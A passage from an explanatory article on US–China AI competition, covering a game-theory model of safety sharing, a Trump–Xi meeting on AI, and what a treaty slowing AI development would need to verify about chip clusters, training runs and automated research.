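In the model of Stafford and colleagues, sharing safety methods can make a disaster more likely, because a state may start using a technology that it had considered too dangerous. In their example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent, but hold it back if the chance is above about 20 per cent. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the risk of a disaster. When enmity is high, states are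 more likely to deploy the technology anyway, so making it safer helps. The model leaves out the possibility that better tests could show a government that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

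None of these announcements commits either country to slow down. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries' relations allowed. The bargain Stafford and Trager describe, which trades technology for restraint, would require the United States to relax the kind of controls it is tightening.

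### What an agreement on pace would have to check

An agreement to slow down would need limits that each government could check. The obvious candidates are limits on the number and size of large computing clusters, the training runs inside them, and the use of AI to automate research.

| What the agreement limits | What a rival government could check today | What it would also need |
|---|---|---|
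| Large computing clusters | Roughly where the largest sites are and how much power they could use | Counts of the chips inside, and of computing power rented abroad |
| Training runs | Very little without access to the site | Trustworthy records of what the chips are doing, and inspectors who can test those records |
| Automated research | Almost nothing | Access to companies' internal systems and staff, and an agreed way to measure automation |

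Clusters of AI chips are the easiest to check because they need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images cannot show how advanced the chips are. A country could also spread its chips over many smaller sites, or use chips in a third country.

A limit on training runs would restrict AI development more directly, but from outside, a cluster training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips or their operators, and a way to check whether the records were complete. Even accurate records would not fully reveal progress, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

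Automated research is the hardest to check because the same agents might be writing an ordinary app or improving the next AI model, and only someone who could read the company's internal records would know which. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see some of this. But METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose, and either government would find it much harder to admit inspectors working for its main rival.

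Fudenberg and Koh found that an agreement can survive some delay in discovering a breach. How much delay each country could accept depends partly on which one is ahead and by how much. If the United States were six months ahead and could discover Chinese cheating within three months, it would probably have time to respond before China overtook it, unless automated research had made China's progress much faster. China would have no such margin, because secret American progress would put it further behind. China might therefore insist on stricter inspections than the United States needed, even though American companies would have more secrets to protect.
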